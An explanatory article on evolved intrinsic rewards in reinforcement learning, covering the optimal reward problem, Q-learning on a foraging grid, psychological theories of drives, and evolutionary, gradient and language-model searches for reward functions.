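# Evolved intrinsic rewards: how a search for better rewards gives learning agents secondary goals

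## Fitness, reward and value in a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is only a number the agent receives after each action, and a rule called the reward function sets its size in each situation. Engineers usually write this rule by hand to reward the result they want. They can also use a search that tries many reward functions, lets untrained agents learn from each, and keeps the one whose agents do best at the designer's task. The chosen function often rewards things the designer never asked for, such as opening boxes or going to places the agent has not visited lately. These extra rewards are called evolved intrinsic rewards. "Evolved" refers to the search, which does for the agent roughly what natural selection did for animals, and "intrinsic" comes from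 psychology, where it describes motivation that needs no outside prize.

### A learner on a grid

As an example, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid. Inner walls divide the grid into four rooms, with gaps to walk through. Food lies in one corner, say the north-east. At each step the agent can move one square north, south, east or west, or it can eat, which works only where the food is. After eating, it reappears on a random square and has to find its way back. Its life lasts 10,000 steps. The food stays in the same corner throughout, but may be in a different corner for the next agent. The layout is a simplified version of one from the experiments in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009).

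The agent's state is the information it has to go on when it chooses an action, which in this world is just the square it occupies. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. Suppose that a meal brings a reward of 1 and everything else brings 0. A good policy then collects many meals and collects them soon. The "soon" comes from a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number slightly below 1 that shrinks a reward the further off it lies. The discounted return, the quantity the agent tries to make large, is

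G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. At γ = 0.99, the setting in the 2009 experiments, a meal ten steps away adds about 0.90 to the return. A meal a hundred steps away adds 0.37, and one five hundred steps away adds less than 0.01.

An agent that does not yet know where the food is cannot work out its return in advance, but it can keep estimates and correct them. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state onwards. Many agents keep a more detailed table, the Q-function, in which the entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a estimates the return from taking that action in that state and choosing well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry for its current state. With a small probability, ε (epsilon), it tries a random action, because otherwise it could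 settle early on a poor habit and never discover a better one.

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a recipe for correcting the table after every single step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the state it has reached. The "max" is the highest entry among the actions b available in s′. The expression in square brackets is a new estimate, equal to r plus the discounted best estimate of future reward. The step size α (alpha) sets how far the old entry moves towards this new estimate.

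Let α be 0.1 and let every entry start at 0. While the agent wanders without finding food, each update gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.99 × 0] = 0, so it learns nothing. Then it happens to try eating in the corner with the food and gets a reward of 1. The square where it reappears has only zeros, so the entry for eating in that corner becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × [1 + 0.99 × 0] = 0.1. Later, the agent steps east into the corner from the next square. That step earns no reward, but the corner now has an entry of 0.1, so the entry for stepping east becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.99 × 0.1] = 0.0099. A second meal raises the entry for eating in the corner to 0.19, provided the agent again reappears on a square whose entries are all zero. With more meals, positive entries spread to squares farther from the food, until the agent can use the table to reach it from any room.

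Watkins's method is guaranteed to bring the table to the true values and the policy to the best one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks in the right way. But this guarantee holds only as the number of steps goes to infinity, and an agent on the grid has 10,000.

### Fitness is not reward, and reward is not value

The designer of this small world wants the agent to eat meals, and measures success with a fitness function. This function takes the complete record of one agent's life and returns a single number, in this case the count of meals. The name comes from biology, where fitness refers to an animal's reproductive success. The agent does not need to see its fitness.

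The agent learns from its reward. The obvious choice is the one above, 1 for a meal and 0 otherwise, because the rewards of a lifetime then add up to exactly the fitness. This is the designer's reward, a step-by-step restatement of the task. But Q-learning can use almost any reward that stays within bounds, and Barto, Singh and Lewis stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* how much freedom that leaves. A reward can depend on the agent's own memory or predictions as well as on the world outside. They cite a machine counterpart of curiosity, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in the early 1990s, in which the agent receives reward when its predictions improve but none for predictions that are already right.

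Suppose the grid agent receives 1 for a meal and a bonus of 0.05 whenever it enters a square that it has not visited in the last fifty steps. Strictly speaking, its state should now include a record of where it has been, since the bonus depends on that. The first step onto a fresh square raises a Q-entry from 0 to 0.005, which can happen long before any meal. If a search had found the bonus, it would be an evolved term in the agent's reward. Visiting fresh squares would then be a secondary goal, meaning something the agent is rewarded for in itself although the fitness function gives no credit for it.

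Value differs from both fitness and reward. When an experienced agent steps into the food corner after a long absence, its fitness does not change, because it has not eaten yet. Its reward for the step is 0.05. The Q-entry for the step is above 1, because in this agent's experience a meal comes next.

The discount factor also shows the gap between fitness and reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor, γ, belongs to the agent and plays no part in calculating fitness. A meal on step 9,000 therefore adds as much to fitness as a meal on step 10, but it adds almost nothing to the return that the newborn agent tries to maximise.

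Reward and value also differ in how long they last and how widely they apply. An agent's table of values starts out blank, and the agent fills it in as it learns about one particular world. Another agent that inherited the table would walk to the wrong corner if its own food lay in the south-west. The reward function is present from the first step and stays fixed for life, and any number of agents can use it in any number of layouts. Singh and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a search for good rewards should capture what is common to all the worlds it tries, while each agent's learning should capture what is particular to its own.

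### Harlow's monkeys and the trouble with drives

Psychologists argued about built-in rewards well before computer scientists did. They call motivation extrinsic when someone does something for a specific rewarding outcome. Intrinsic motivation is "doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable", in the words of Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whom Singh and colleagues quote in the 2009 paper. The term seems to go back to a 1950 paper by Harry Harlow, who studied how rhesus monkeys handle objects. His monkeys worked energetically at complicated mechanical puzzles for hours, although solving them brought no food or other external reward. Harlow concluded that monkeys must have a drive to manipulate things.

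He needed an extra drive because the most influential theory of the time, Clark Hull's, could not explain this behaviour. Hull held that all motivation starts from bodily needs. A lack of food or water, for example, sets up a primary drive (hunger or thirst). The drive energises behaviour, and whatever reduces the drive reinforces the behaviour that came before it. All other motives derive from these drives. A neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies the reduction of a drive becomes a secondary reinforcer, able to reinforce behaviour itself. The theory is modelled on the thermostat-like regulation that keeps body temperature and blood chemistry within limits. Engineers have found this easy to copy in robots that monitor their batteries and count a recharge that makes up a shortfall as reward.

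Singh and colleagues summarize the findings against Hull, drawing largely on a survey by Deci and Ryan. Animals eagerly eat things that do nothing for their bodily needs, they keep their food preferences when they are not hungry, and the texture and temperature of a food affect how much of it they eat. Animals with no unmet bodily needs will also work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain. The findings on exploration are the hardest to reconcile with Hull's theory. Under some conditions, hungry rats explore unfamiliar spaces when they could be eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Experimenters can even train an animal to do something else by rewarding it with a chance to explore.

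A follower of Hull could reply that exploration may be a secondary reinforcer, which an animal comes to like because exploring has so often led to food. Two observations count against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with the relief of hunger. And a secondary reinforcer fades unless it continues to be paired with the primary one, whereas the chance to explore stays reinforcing without such pairing. The second observation seems stronger, because an early start leaves less time for learning but doesn't rule it out.

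Careful exploration helps an animal to forage and to escape, and neither side in this dispute doubted that it is useful. They disagreed about whether an individual animal explores because exploring brought it benefits earlier in its life or because it was born with the inclination. Singh and colleagues judge that most of the evidence favours the inborn inclination. They also infer that natural selection probably made exploration and play enjoyable because these activities helped ancestors to reproduce.

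### Inside and outside, primary and secondary

In an animal, every reward signal arises in the brain, so Barto and colleagues reject the idea that extrinsic reward comes from outside the agent and intrinsic reward from inside. Both kinds of reward depend on information from inside and outside the animal. The reward from eating a piece of fruit depends on the fruit and on how full the animal already is, while the reward from curiosity depends on outside events and on how well the animal can predict them.

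The same point changes the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies the agent's reward. An animal's learning system has an environment with two layers, the outside world and the rest of the animal's body and brain. The inner layer includes the machinery that produces reward signals. The learning system cannot rewrite that machinery at will, so it has to treat it as part of its surroundings. An evolved reward function is part of this inner layer.

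Findings on exploration are evidence against equating intrinsic reward with learned reward, as Hull in effect did. The word "secondary" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings here. Psychologists call a reward primary if it is innate and secondary if the animal acquired it through learning. In a reinforcement-learning agent, the reward function corresponds to primary reward, and the value function is the basis of secondary reward, since a state that predicts reward comes to attract the agent as reward itself does. An evolved reward for play is therefore primary in the psychologists' sense, even where play is a secondary goal in the sense that it ranks below the designer's own goal.

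On the grid the terms fall out as follows.

| What attracts the agent | Where it comes from | Psychologist's term | Does fitness count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | Reward function | Primary, extrinsic | Yes |
| Entering a fresh square | Reward function | Primary, intrinsic | No: a secondary goal |
| The square next to the food | Value function | Secondary | No: it only predicts a meal |

Primary rewards of either kind can create secondary ones. A gap in the wall that leads to a room the agent has not entered for a while gains a high value because it gives access to fresh squares, just as the square beside the food gains a high value because it gives access to a meal. The first two rows of the table are less distinct than they look, and Singh and colleagues argue that extrinsic and intrinsic reward differ only in degree.

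### Selection as a search procedure

Natural selection gave animals their primary rewards over many generations. A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection on a computer, and it can search for a reward function just as it can search for the shape of an antenna. Each candidate reward function is a short list of numbers. For the grid agent, the list might contain the reward for a meal and the reward for a fresh square. The algorithm starts with a population of, say, fifty random lists. To score a list, it gives that reward function to new agents, lets each learn for a lifetime in several layouts, and averages the number of meals they eat. Selection then discards the low-scoring lists and makes the high-scoring ones parents. Crossover builds a new list from two parents, perhaps taking the meal reward from one and the fresh-square reward from the other, and mutation slightly changes some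 of the numbers at random. The new lists form the next generation, and the cycle repeats. Each agent's learning during its one life is therefore an inner process within an outer search over reward functions. The outer search counts only meals, so a reward for fresh squares will tend to spread through the population if the agents that learn from it eat more.

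## The optimal reward problem

A genetic algorithm is one way to find a good reward function, and trying every candidate in turn is another. Both look for the same thing, which Singh and colleagues define exactly in their 2010 article. They call it the optimal reward function, and later papers call the task of finding it the optimal reward problem. For an agent A, the definition is

r* = arg max 𝔼[F(h)] over all r in R_A, with E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

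In the formula, A is the agent with its learning rule, senses, memory and everything else except its reward fixed. A(r) is that agent when it learns from the reward function r. E is one environment, and P is the environment distribution, which gives the probability of each environment the designer cares about. For the grid with food in one corner, P might give a probability of 1/4 to the food being in each corner. The history h is the record of A(r)'s life in E, and F(h) is the fitness of that life.

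The sign "~" marks a random draw. The environment is drawn from P, and two lives in the same environment will differ because the agent sometimes acts at random. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over both sources of randomness. R_A is the set of reward functions the search can choose from, and "arg max" selects the one whose agents have the highest average fitness.

The definition leaves most of these choices to the designer. F can be any rule that assigns a number to an agent's lifetime. In the 2009 paper, the environments had to be Markov decision processes, in which the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The 2010 version drops that restriction, so it also covers agents that cannot observe everything they need. It also requires R_A to contain the designer's reward. The word "optimal" is a little stronger than the theory needs. Singh and colleagues note that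 their arguments only require some reward functions to give an advantage over others, and don't depend on finding the best one.

### One search inside another

In the inner search, the agent learns behaviour that earns the reward r. The outer search compares reward functions by F alone, not by how much reward the agents collect. A reward function that gave the grid agent 1,000 points for every step would still come last if its agents ate nothing.

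Singh and colleagues score each reward function by averaging over many complete lives of the agent. They repeat this with different values of the agent's step size α and exploration rate ε and keep the highest average, so that each reward function gets the learning settings that suit it best. One experiment required about 108 billion steps for each setting of α and ε, because it compared 54,000 reward functions over 200 environments, with lives of 10,000 steps.

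### An example with two environments

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two environments, an open grid and a maze, and two reward functions. The first is the designer's reward, which gives 1 for each meal and nothing else. The second adds a bonus for entering new squares. In the open grid, an agent with the designer's reward soon finds the food and eats 10 meals in its life. The bonus leads the agent to wander off, so it eats only 7. In the maze, the agent with the designer's reward never reaches the food, while the agent with the bonus keeps moving until it finds the food and eats 5 meals.

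| Reward function | Meals in open grid | Meals in maze | Average at odds 0.5 and 0.5 | Average at odds 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meals only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Meals plus bonus | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6.6 |

The reward with the bonus is optimal if the two environments are equally likely, but the designer's reward is optimal if four agents in five live in the open grid. Both rewards average 6.25 meals when the open grid has a probability of 0.625, and above that probability the designer's reward is better. The two cases have the same agent, fitness function and pair of rewards, and differ only in the environment distribution.

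Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that a distribution of environments is equivalent to a single environment that begins with a coin toss to decide where the agent will live. The odds are then a fact about the world the designer is building for. The choice of an average also matters, because a designer who cared most about the worst case would prefer the bonus at either set of odds. In this example, the bonus guarantees 5 meals, while the designer's reward may bring none.

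### Why the optimal reward cannot do worse

Whatever the odds, the optimal reward does at least as well in expected fitness as the designer's reward. The proof takes one line. The designer's reward is in R_A, and no member of R_A has a higher expected fitness than r*. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, write the result as an inequality:

U(r*) ≥ U(designer's reward)

Here U(r) is the expected fitness of the agent that learns from r. The inequality holds for every agent and every environment. Sorg notes that it also holds when the agent and the designer add up reward differently, for instance when the agent discounts future reward and the designer does not.

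This guarantee holds by construction, because the designer's reward is one of the candidates. It doesn't show how large the gain is, so evidence of a large gain has to come from experiments. In the example, the optimal reward gains one meal at equal odds. At odds of 0.8 and 0.2 it gains nothing, because the optimal reward is then the designer's reward. Bratman and colleagues add that the two sides are always equal when the agent is unlimited, meaning that it can already find the fitness-maximising behaviour from the designer's reward.

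The guarantee covers only the average across environments, not each environment. At equal odds, the agents in the open grid eat 7 meals with the optimal reward, though they could have eaten 10. The guarantee also depends on the requirement that Singh and colleagues added in 2010. If R_A contained only rewards for opening boxes, the best of them might be much worse than a plain reward for meals.

A search can only estimate expected fitness from a limited number of lives. The highest of 54,000 estimates is probably high partly by luck, so the winning reward needs a second test. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) chose rewards using runs of 10,000 steps, then measured the chosen rewards on runs of 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

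The inequality also leaves out the computing time needed for the search. Bratman and colleagues say that a reward function "weakly mitigates" an agent's limitations if it gives higher expected fitness than the designer's reward, however long it took to find. For strong mitigation, a designer with a fixed amount of computing time must do better by using part of it to search for a reward than by using all of it for the agent's planning or learning. They add that weak mitigation can still be useful in practice if many later agents use the same reward function, because the search is done only once.

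### What the reward captures and what the agent learns

The definition leaves open what an optimal reward will look like. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the reward should capture what the environments have in common, and that each agent's value function should capture what is particular to its own environment.

On the grid, a bonus for standing in the north-east corner helps the quarter of agents whose food is there and misleads the rest, so it will tend to lower the average. A reward for eating helps in all four layouts, and the agent can learn the right corner for itself because the food stays there for life. But if every environment drawn from P had its food in the north-east, the search might well add a bonus for that corner to the reward.

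The agent's learning rule, senses and memory are also the same in every test environment, so Singh and colleagues count the agent as part of its own environment. Their first hypothesis includes interactions between the agent's structure and its environments. They expect both kinds of motivation to emerge this way. Food is present in every environment and leads to extrinsic reward, while play and exploration lead to intrinsic reward if they help this kind of learner in every environment.

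Their experiments can only partly confirm this division of labour. In the worlds with boxes and with water, the candidate reward functions could depend on the agent's hunger, its thirst or the state of the boxes, but not on its location. No candidate could encode where the food was, so the experiments could not test whether the search would wrongly build that knowledge into the reward.

### Replacing the designer's reward or adding to it

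In the definition, r is the agent's entire reward, and the optimal r need not resemble the designer's, so the search may replace the designer's reward altogether. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019), the agent learns only from a reward produced by a neural network with a memory of the agent's whole life. An outer process adjusts the network to increase the designer's reward, discounted and summed over the lifetime and averaged over random tasks and random starting policies. The network takes the designer's reward as one of its inputs, so the agent still gets information about the task, but only through the learned reward.

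The alternative is to keep the designer's reward and add something to it. In Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, the agent's reward is

agent's reward = designer's reward + λ · learned term

where the number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the learned term. The agent improves its policy on the sum, while the outer process changes the learned term only so as to increase the designer's reward. In their experiments on Atari video games, they tried values of λ from 0.003 to 0.05.

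Addition makes the guarantee easy to secure, because the designer's reward is automatically in the set if the learned term can be zero everywhere. With replacement, someone has to make sure it is included. An added term can have a large influence even when its weight is small, so addition is not necessarily the more cautious choice, even though the designer's reward is always present. The grid agent receives no designer's reward on most steps, when it isn't eating, so an added term is its only reward on those steps. At 0.05 for each fresh square, twenty fresh squares give as much reward as a meal, before discounting. An unrestricted learned term could even cancel the designer's reward and replace it, so the two methods differ only when there are limits on the term.

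In their foraging world, Singh and colleagues built the agent's reward as a weighted sum of two terms, one for eating and one for actions the agent had not taken recently. The search set both weights. The possible rewards included the designer's reward, with a weight of 1 on eating and 0 on the other term, and rewards that punished eating.

### Optimal for which agent, from which set, and for how long?

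Bratman and colleagues stress that whether a reward function is optimal depends on the agent, the environment and the designer's objective. A reward that is optimal for one learner may therefore be a poor choice for another in the same environment.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis showed that the best reward depends on the agent by varying how many steps ahead a planning agent could look. They searched for the best reward separately at each depth from 0 to 9, in a small world where the agent has to find food. At depth 0 the agent acts at random whatever its reward, so all reward functions perform equally well. At depth 8 or more it can foresee a meal from any square, and no reward improves on the designer's. Between these depths, the reward found by the search improved performance. At some depths, an agent with that reward did at least as well as one that looked two steps further ahead with the designer's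 reward.

The set R_A matters because a reward function can use only the features that the designer allows and the agent can represent. If the agent in the open grid and maze example can sense which of the two it is in, and the reward may depend on this, a new reward function can give the bonus only in the maze. Its agents eat 10 meals in the open grid and 5 in the maze, averaging 7.5 at equal odds and 9 at odds of 0.8 and 0.2. It beats both earlier rewards, each of which was optimal in the smaller set at one set of odds. Enlarging the set can never lower the best expected fitness in it, but it gives the search more candidates to test.

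Sorg tested how the best reward function depends on the length of an agent's life. A Q-learning agent lives on a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Worms are easy to get because the agent can stay in their corner and eat. To catch a fish, it has to pick up a worm and carry it to the fish's corner without eating it, then go back for another worm before it can catch the next fish. Each candidate reward function assigns one number to having just eaten a fish, one to having just eaten a worm and one to all other times. Sorg searched for the best three numbers separately for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

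With the optimal rewards, agents that lived for up to 25,000 steps got almost all their fitness from worms, and agents that lived for 26,000 steps or more got almost all of it from fish. Sorg compared these rewards with the designer's reward plus the constant that worked best. Adding the same number to every reward still ranks fish above worms, but it changes how a Q-learning agent explores. With that reward, agents did not switch from worms to fish until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. The optimal reward's advantage was small for lifetimes up to 25,000 steps and levelled off at about 450 units of fitness for lifetimes beyond 40,000.

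The most surprising optimal rewards were for lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, in which the agent has time to learn to fish but too little time left to benefit from it. These rewards strongly favored eating worms and heavily penalized eating fish, the opposite of the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps, the optimal reward switched to favoring fish and heavily penalizing worms, so that the agent would not eat its bait. The switch also depended on the exploration rate, because an agent that acts at random more often is more likely to eat the worm on the way and needs a longer life before fishing becomes the better choice.

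These results depend on a fitness function that covers the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning. Some recent work that uses language models to help design reward functions keeps the arg max but changes what F measures. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) and *MLREF* (2026) apply F to the agent or the policy that training produces. Meals missed during training then don't lower fitness, so a reward that leads to slower learning but a better final policy can score higher than one that would be best over a whole lifetime.

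## How evolutionary search finds a reward function

Singh and colleagues found their best rewards by testing every candidate on a long list. An evolutionary search builds new candidates from those that scored well, so it mostly tests rewards similar to them. It may therefore miss a good reward that looks quite different.

### One generation, step by step

The search needs a description of each reward function that it can copy and alter, such as the grid agent's short list of rewards for a meal and a fresh square. A mutation might turn the list (1, 0.05) into (1, 0.08), and a crossover with (0.6, 0.3) might produce (1, 0.3). *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) uses a much longer list, in which mutations change the reward at each time step of the video game Pong. This allows fine detail, but longer games need more numbers, and a reward tied to step 400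 may not suit the next game, where the ball is somewhere else at that step.

With an encoding in place, the search runs like this:

```
create N random reward functions
repeat for G generations:
    draw M environments from P
    for each reward function r:
        for each of the M environments:
            create an untrained agent
            let it live for T steps, learning from r
            record the fitness F of its life
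        score of r = average of its M fitness values
    choose the highest-scoring reward functions as parents
    build N new reward functions by crossover and mutation
test the best reward functions again on new lives
return the winner
```

Each life starts with an untrained agent because an agent that kept its old Q-table would get credit for what it had learned from a different reward. All the candidates in a generation also face the same environments, so that one reward can't beat another just because its agents drew easier ones. Dabney and Barto (2010) took this precaution in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* when they compared rewards on a grid where some placements of food and water are far harder than others.

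The algorithm uses only the scores. It needs no formula for how a reward affects behaviour, so it works with any kind of agent and any fitness function the designer can compute.

### What a search costs

The cost in simulated steps is

candidates × environments × steps per life

where the number of candidates is the population size times the number of generations. Take a population of 50, 40 generations, 200 environments and lives of 10,000 steps. This search tests 2,000 candidates and simulates 4 billion steps. The exhaustive search of 108 billion steps, which used the same number of environments and the same lifetime, was 27 times as long. All of the saving comes from testing fewer candidates, since each one costs 2 million steps either way.

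The saving matters more as reward functions get larger. If each number in the list can take ten values, four numbers allow 10,000 different rewards and eight allow 100 million. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, calls the near-exhaustive method "quite time-consuming".

A designer can also save steps by testing each candidate in fewer environments, but then luck plays a larger part in the scores. Halving the random error in a score takes four times as many lives. Running lives in parallel on different processors shortens the wait for results, but an evolutionary search can do this only within a generation, because the next generation can't start until the scores are in. An exhaustive search can run every life at once.

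None of this shows that selection and mutation help. Perhaps 2,000 random rewards would include one just as good. Sabína Gulčíková's *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this on a standard control task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. Gulčíková evolved mathematical expressions that add to the agent's reward, using a fitness function that favours smooth learning and a good final policy. In some cases, agents with an evolved expression learned up to 15 times faster than agents without one. Randomly generated expressions also helped somewhat. Evolved expressions did better than random ones mainly with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts a neural-network policy directly, and less clearly with a neural-network version of Q-learning. So on an easy task, part of the gain may come from having almost any extra reward. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026)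 similarly compares CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method for optimizing lists of numbers, with random search on an equal budget.

### Rewards as small programs

A list of numbers covers only the cases that the designer has laid out in advance. Genetic programming relaxes this limit by making each candidate a small computer program, which reads the agent's situation and outputs a reward. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used a system called PushGP. Its programs work with a stack, a pile of values from which each instruction takes its inputs and to which it returns its result. In the following invented program, "hungry" and "thirsty" each equal 1 when true and 0 when false:

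hungry  −0.5  ×  thirsty  −0.1  ×  +

The program puts the value of "hungry" on the stack, then −0.5, and multiplies the two. It does the same with "thirsty" and −0.1, then adds the two products. An agent that is both hungry and thirsty gets −0.6, one that is only hungry gets −0.5, and one that is neither gets 0. A mutation could change −0.1 to 0.2, or replace "thirsty" with the column of the grid where the agent stands. Crossover could join the first half of this program to the second half of another.

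Niekum tested PushGP in the hungry–thirsty world, a six-by-six grid where the agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Fitness was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. In the first version, the reward program had two inputs, hunger and thirst, the same two that Singh and colleagues had used in their exhaustive search. The evolved reward gave higher lifetime fitness than the best one they found. With two yes-or-no inputs, any reward program comes down to four numbers, one for each combination, so greater expressive power can't explain the improvement. Niekum attributes it to evolution being able to settle on values between the preset ones that the exhaustive search could try.

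The second version added the agent's horizontal and vertical position to hunger and thirst. With 36 squares and four combinations of hunger and thirst, there are 144 possible situations. If a table could assign any of ten values to each situation, there would be 10¹⁴⁴ possible tables, too many to search exhaustively. PushGP still found a reward slightly better than its two-variable one. The four-variable search trailed the two-variable search until about the tenth generation, then stayed ahead.

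The exhaustive experiments left open whether a search would wrongly build the food's location into the reward, and this result bears on that question. Niekum's programs could have favoured a particular corner, and some probably did, but such a program would do badly on average. Niekum doesn't print the winning program, so it's unclear how it used the position. It may have favoured corners in general, since food and water only appear there.

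Niekum then added two distractors in one run and four in another. These were variables unrelated to the task that took random whole-number values from 0 to 4. Each distractor multiplies the number of possible inputs by five, yet progress slowed only a little. Niekum suggests that such methods may work on much larger problems. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because these are early results from a single small world. Random noise is also easier to discard than a variable that is useful in some environments and misleading in others.

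*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) lists three classes of problem where searching for a reward function might be particularly useful: distributions of environments, environments that change over time, and short lifetimes. A reward suits more layouts than an inherited table of values does. Similarly, a reward that keeps the agent looking for food still helps when the food moves halfway through the agent's life. An agent with a short life may die before it learns anything from a rare reward for eating, and more frequent rewards can speed up its learning.

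William Langdon, a computer scientist who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, describes the gains that Niekum and colleagues report as statistically significant but apparently slight when the environment stays the same, and larger when it changes or the agents are short-lived. By his account, the evolved programs in their article added a term to the usual reward rather than replacing it. *Evolution of reward functions for reinforcement learning* (Niekum, Spector and Barto, 2011) gives a short overview of the approach and refers readers to a fuller report for the results.

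### Evolving numbers or following a gradient

In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya evolve lists of numbers that hold both rewards and the settings that control the agent's learning updates and exploration. This avoids repeating the whole search for each combination of settings, whereas Singh and colleagues did repeat it. Elfwing and colleagues restrict the rewards to shaping terms, which can help an agent learn faster but cannot change which behaviour is optimal. Niekum instead seeks a reward that defines a new, easier problem whose solution is closely related to that of the original.

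Uchibe and Doya had also evolved intrinsic rewards for small robots called Cyber Rodents, in work published in 2008. Niekum classes these rewards as shaping, meaning an aid to learning, but Barto and colleagues describe a robot that maximises intrinsic reward and treats extrinsic rewards as constraints. In their description, the intrinsic reward is the robot's objective.

All these searches find out by trial whether a larger bonus for fresh squares would raise fitness, whereas a gradient method calculates it. The gradient lists how fast fitness changes as each number in the reward function changes. The method moves every number slightly in the direction that raises fitness, then repeats the process.

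The difficulty is that reward affects fitness indirectly. It changes the Q-values, these change the agent's choices, and the choices change what happens to the agent and what it learns next. Dabney and Barto follow this chain through a whole life. Their agent learns with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and picks action a in state s with probability

π(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

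where the sum runs over all available actions b and the number τ (tau) sets how random the choice is. An agent that always took the highest entry would switch abruptly when one entry overtook another, and there would be no useful slope at that point. Here a small change in a Q-value produces a small change in behaviour. After each life, the method works backwards from the last step to the first, adding up the ways in which each reward influenced fitness. It then adjusts the reward function, and a new life begins.

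In the hungry–thirsty world this took over 100 rounds but only minutes of computing, and Dabney and Barto judge it significantly faster than exhaustive or genetic search. The reward it found was almost as good as the best one from the exhaustive search, and almost as good as a simple handwritten reward that gave 1 for ceasing to be hungry and −0.1 otherwise. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the method is fast than that this world requires a search.

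Dabney and Barto's faster method requires them to know the equation for fitness and assume that it varies smoothly with the reward. When an agent's life earns no fitness, there is no gradient, so they change the reward function partly at random. They also report many local peaks, where every small change to the reward function lowers fitness even though a better one exists elsewhere. A varied population offers some protection because it can explore several peaks at once.

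Someone who already knows the optimal value function could skip the search and use that function as the reward, but in a three-room grid, agents with this reward did no better than agents with random negative rewards. They spent most of their time at a single square that was not the goal, apparently because they had found a loop of squares with positive reward and preferred it to reaching the goal.

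In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis introduced a gradient method called policy gradient for reward design. It is for agents that choose actions by looking ahead, so it needs a model of the environment and a planner whose choices vary smoothly with the reward. Zheng and colleagues later derived a version for agents that learn a policy directly. Their method needs the formula for the agent's learning update, which it uses to calculate how a small change in the learned reward term would alter the next policy, and how that policy would affect the designer's reward. They tested it with two standard learning algorithms, one on Atari games and the other on simulated robots, and compared each with the same algorithm learning from the designer's reward alone.

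The choice between gradient methods and evolution depends mostly on what the designer can differentiate. Gradient methods require the designer to differentiate through the agent's equations. Evolution can work without knowing those equations, and it can change the structure of a reward program as well as its numerical parameters, but it needs many more agent lifetimes than gradient methods do.

### Language models that rewrite reward code

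Random changes to ordinary computer code usually break it. A language model can make changes that run and have a recognisable purpose, so it can be used for mutation and crossover instead. The best-known example is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented in 2024. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains an agent on each. Eureka then selects the reward function whose agent scores best on a measure of task success, and the model uses feedback from the training to write an improved batch. According to *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, work of this kind produces rewards that outperform expert-written ones on most of the tasks tried.

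Eureka keeps the main parts of the older algorithm, which are a population of candidates, newly trained agents and a fixed measure of success set by the designer, but it uses a language model to generate new candidates. Because the model was trained on a great deal of code and text, it can propose sensible terms from the start. The search may therefore need far fewer candidates, although each now also requires a call to the model. The proposals also reflect the model's training data, and Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) argue in *Habitats* that this can narrow the search. If one model both picks the best candidates and rewrites them, selection favors the kinds of candidates it already tends to write.

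### Habitats, a search without a task

Bolouri and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the job between two separately prompted roles. The Planner looks at the whole population and decides how many new rewards to request, then picks up to three parents and writes a short instruction for each new reward. The Mutator turns each instruction into a Python reward function, retrying up to three times if the code fails to run. One instruction for the Cheetah, a simulated running robot, read "Smooth Retro Runner: High-Speed Coordinated Backward Gallop", and the resulting policy learned to run backwards.

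The Planner needs to know which rewards lead to different behaviour, and comparing code can't show that, since two quite different programs may teach an agent the same thing. Habitats therefore scores every policy on every reward in the population. The scores form a grid called the cross-fitness matrix. An invented example with three policies and a random one might look like this:

| Policy | Reward for running | Reward for jumping | Reward for crawling |
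|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to run | 900 | 20 | 310 |
| Trained to jump | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Trained to crawl | 400 | 5 | 280 |
| Random actions | 10 | 8 | 15 |

A reward and its policy survive only if the policy scores higher on that reward than random actions do and no other policy in the population scores better. In this example, the running and jumping rewards survive. The crawling reward does not, because the policy trained to run scores 310 on it, while the policy trained to crawl scores only 280. A policy can be outscored on its own reward because each policy gets limited training.

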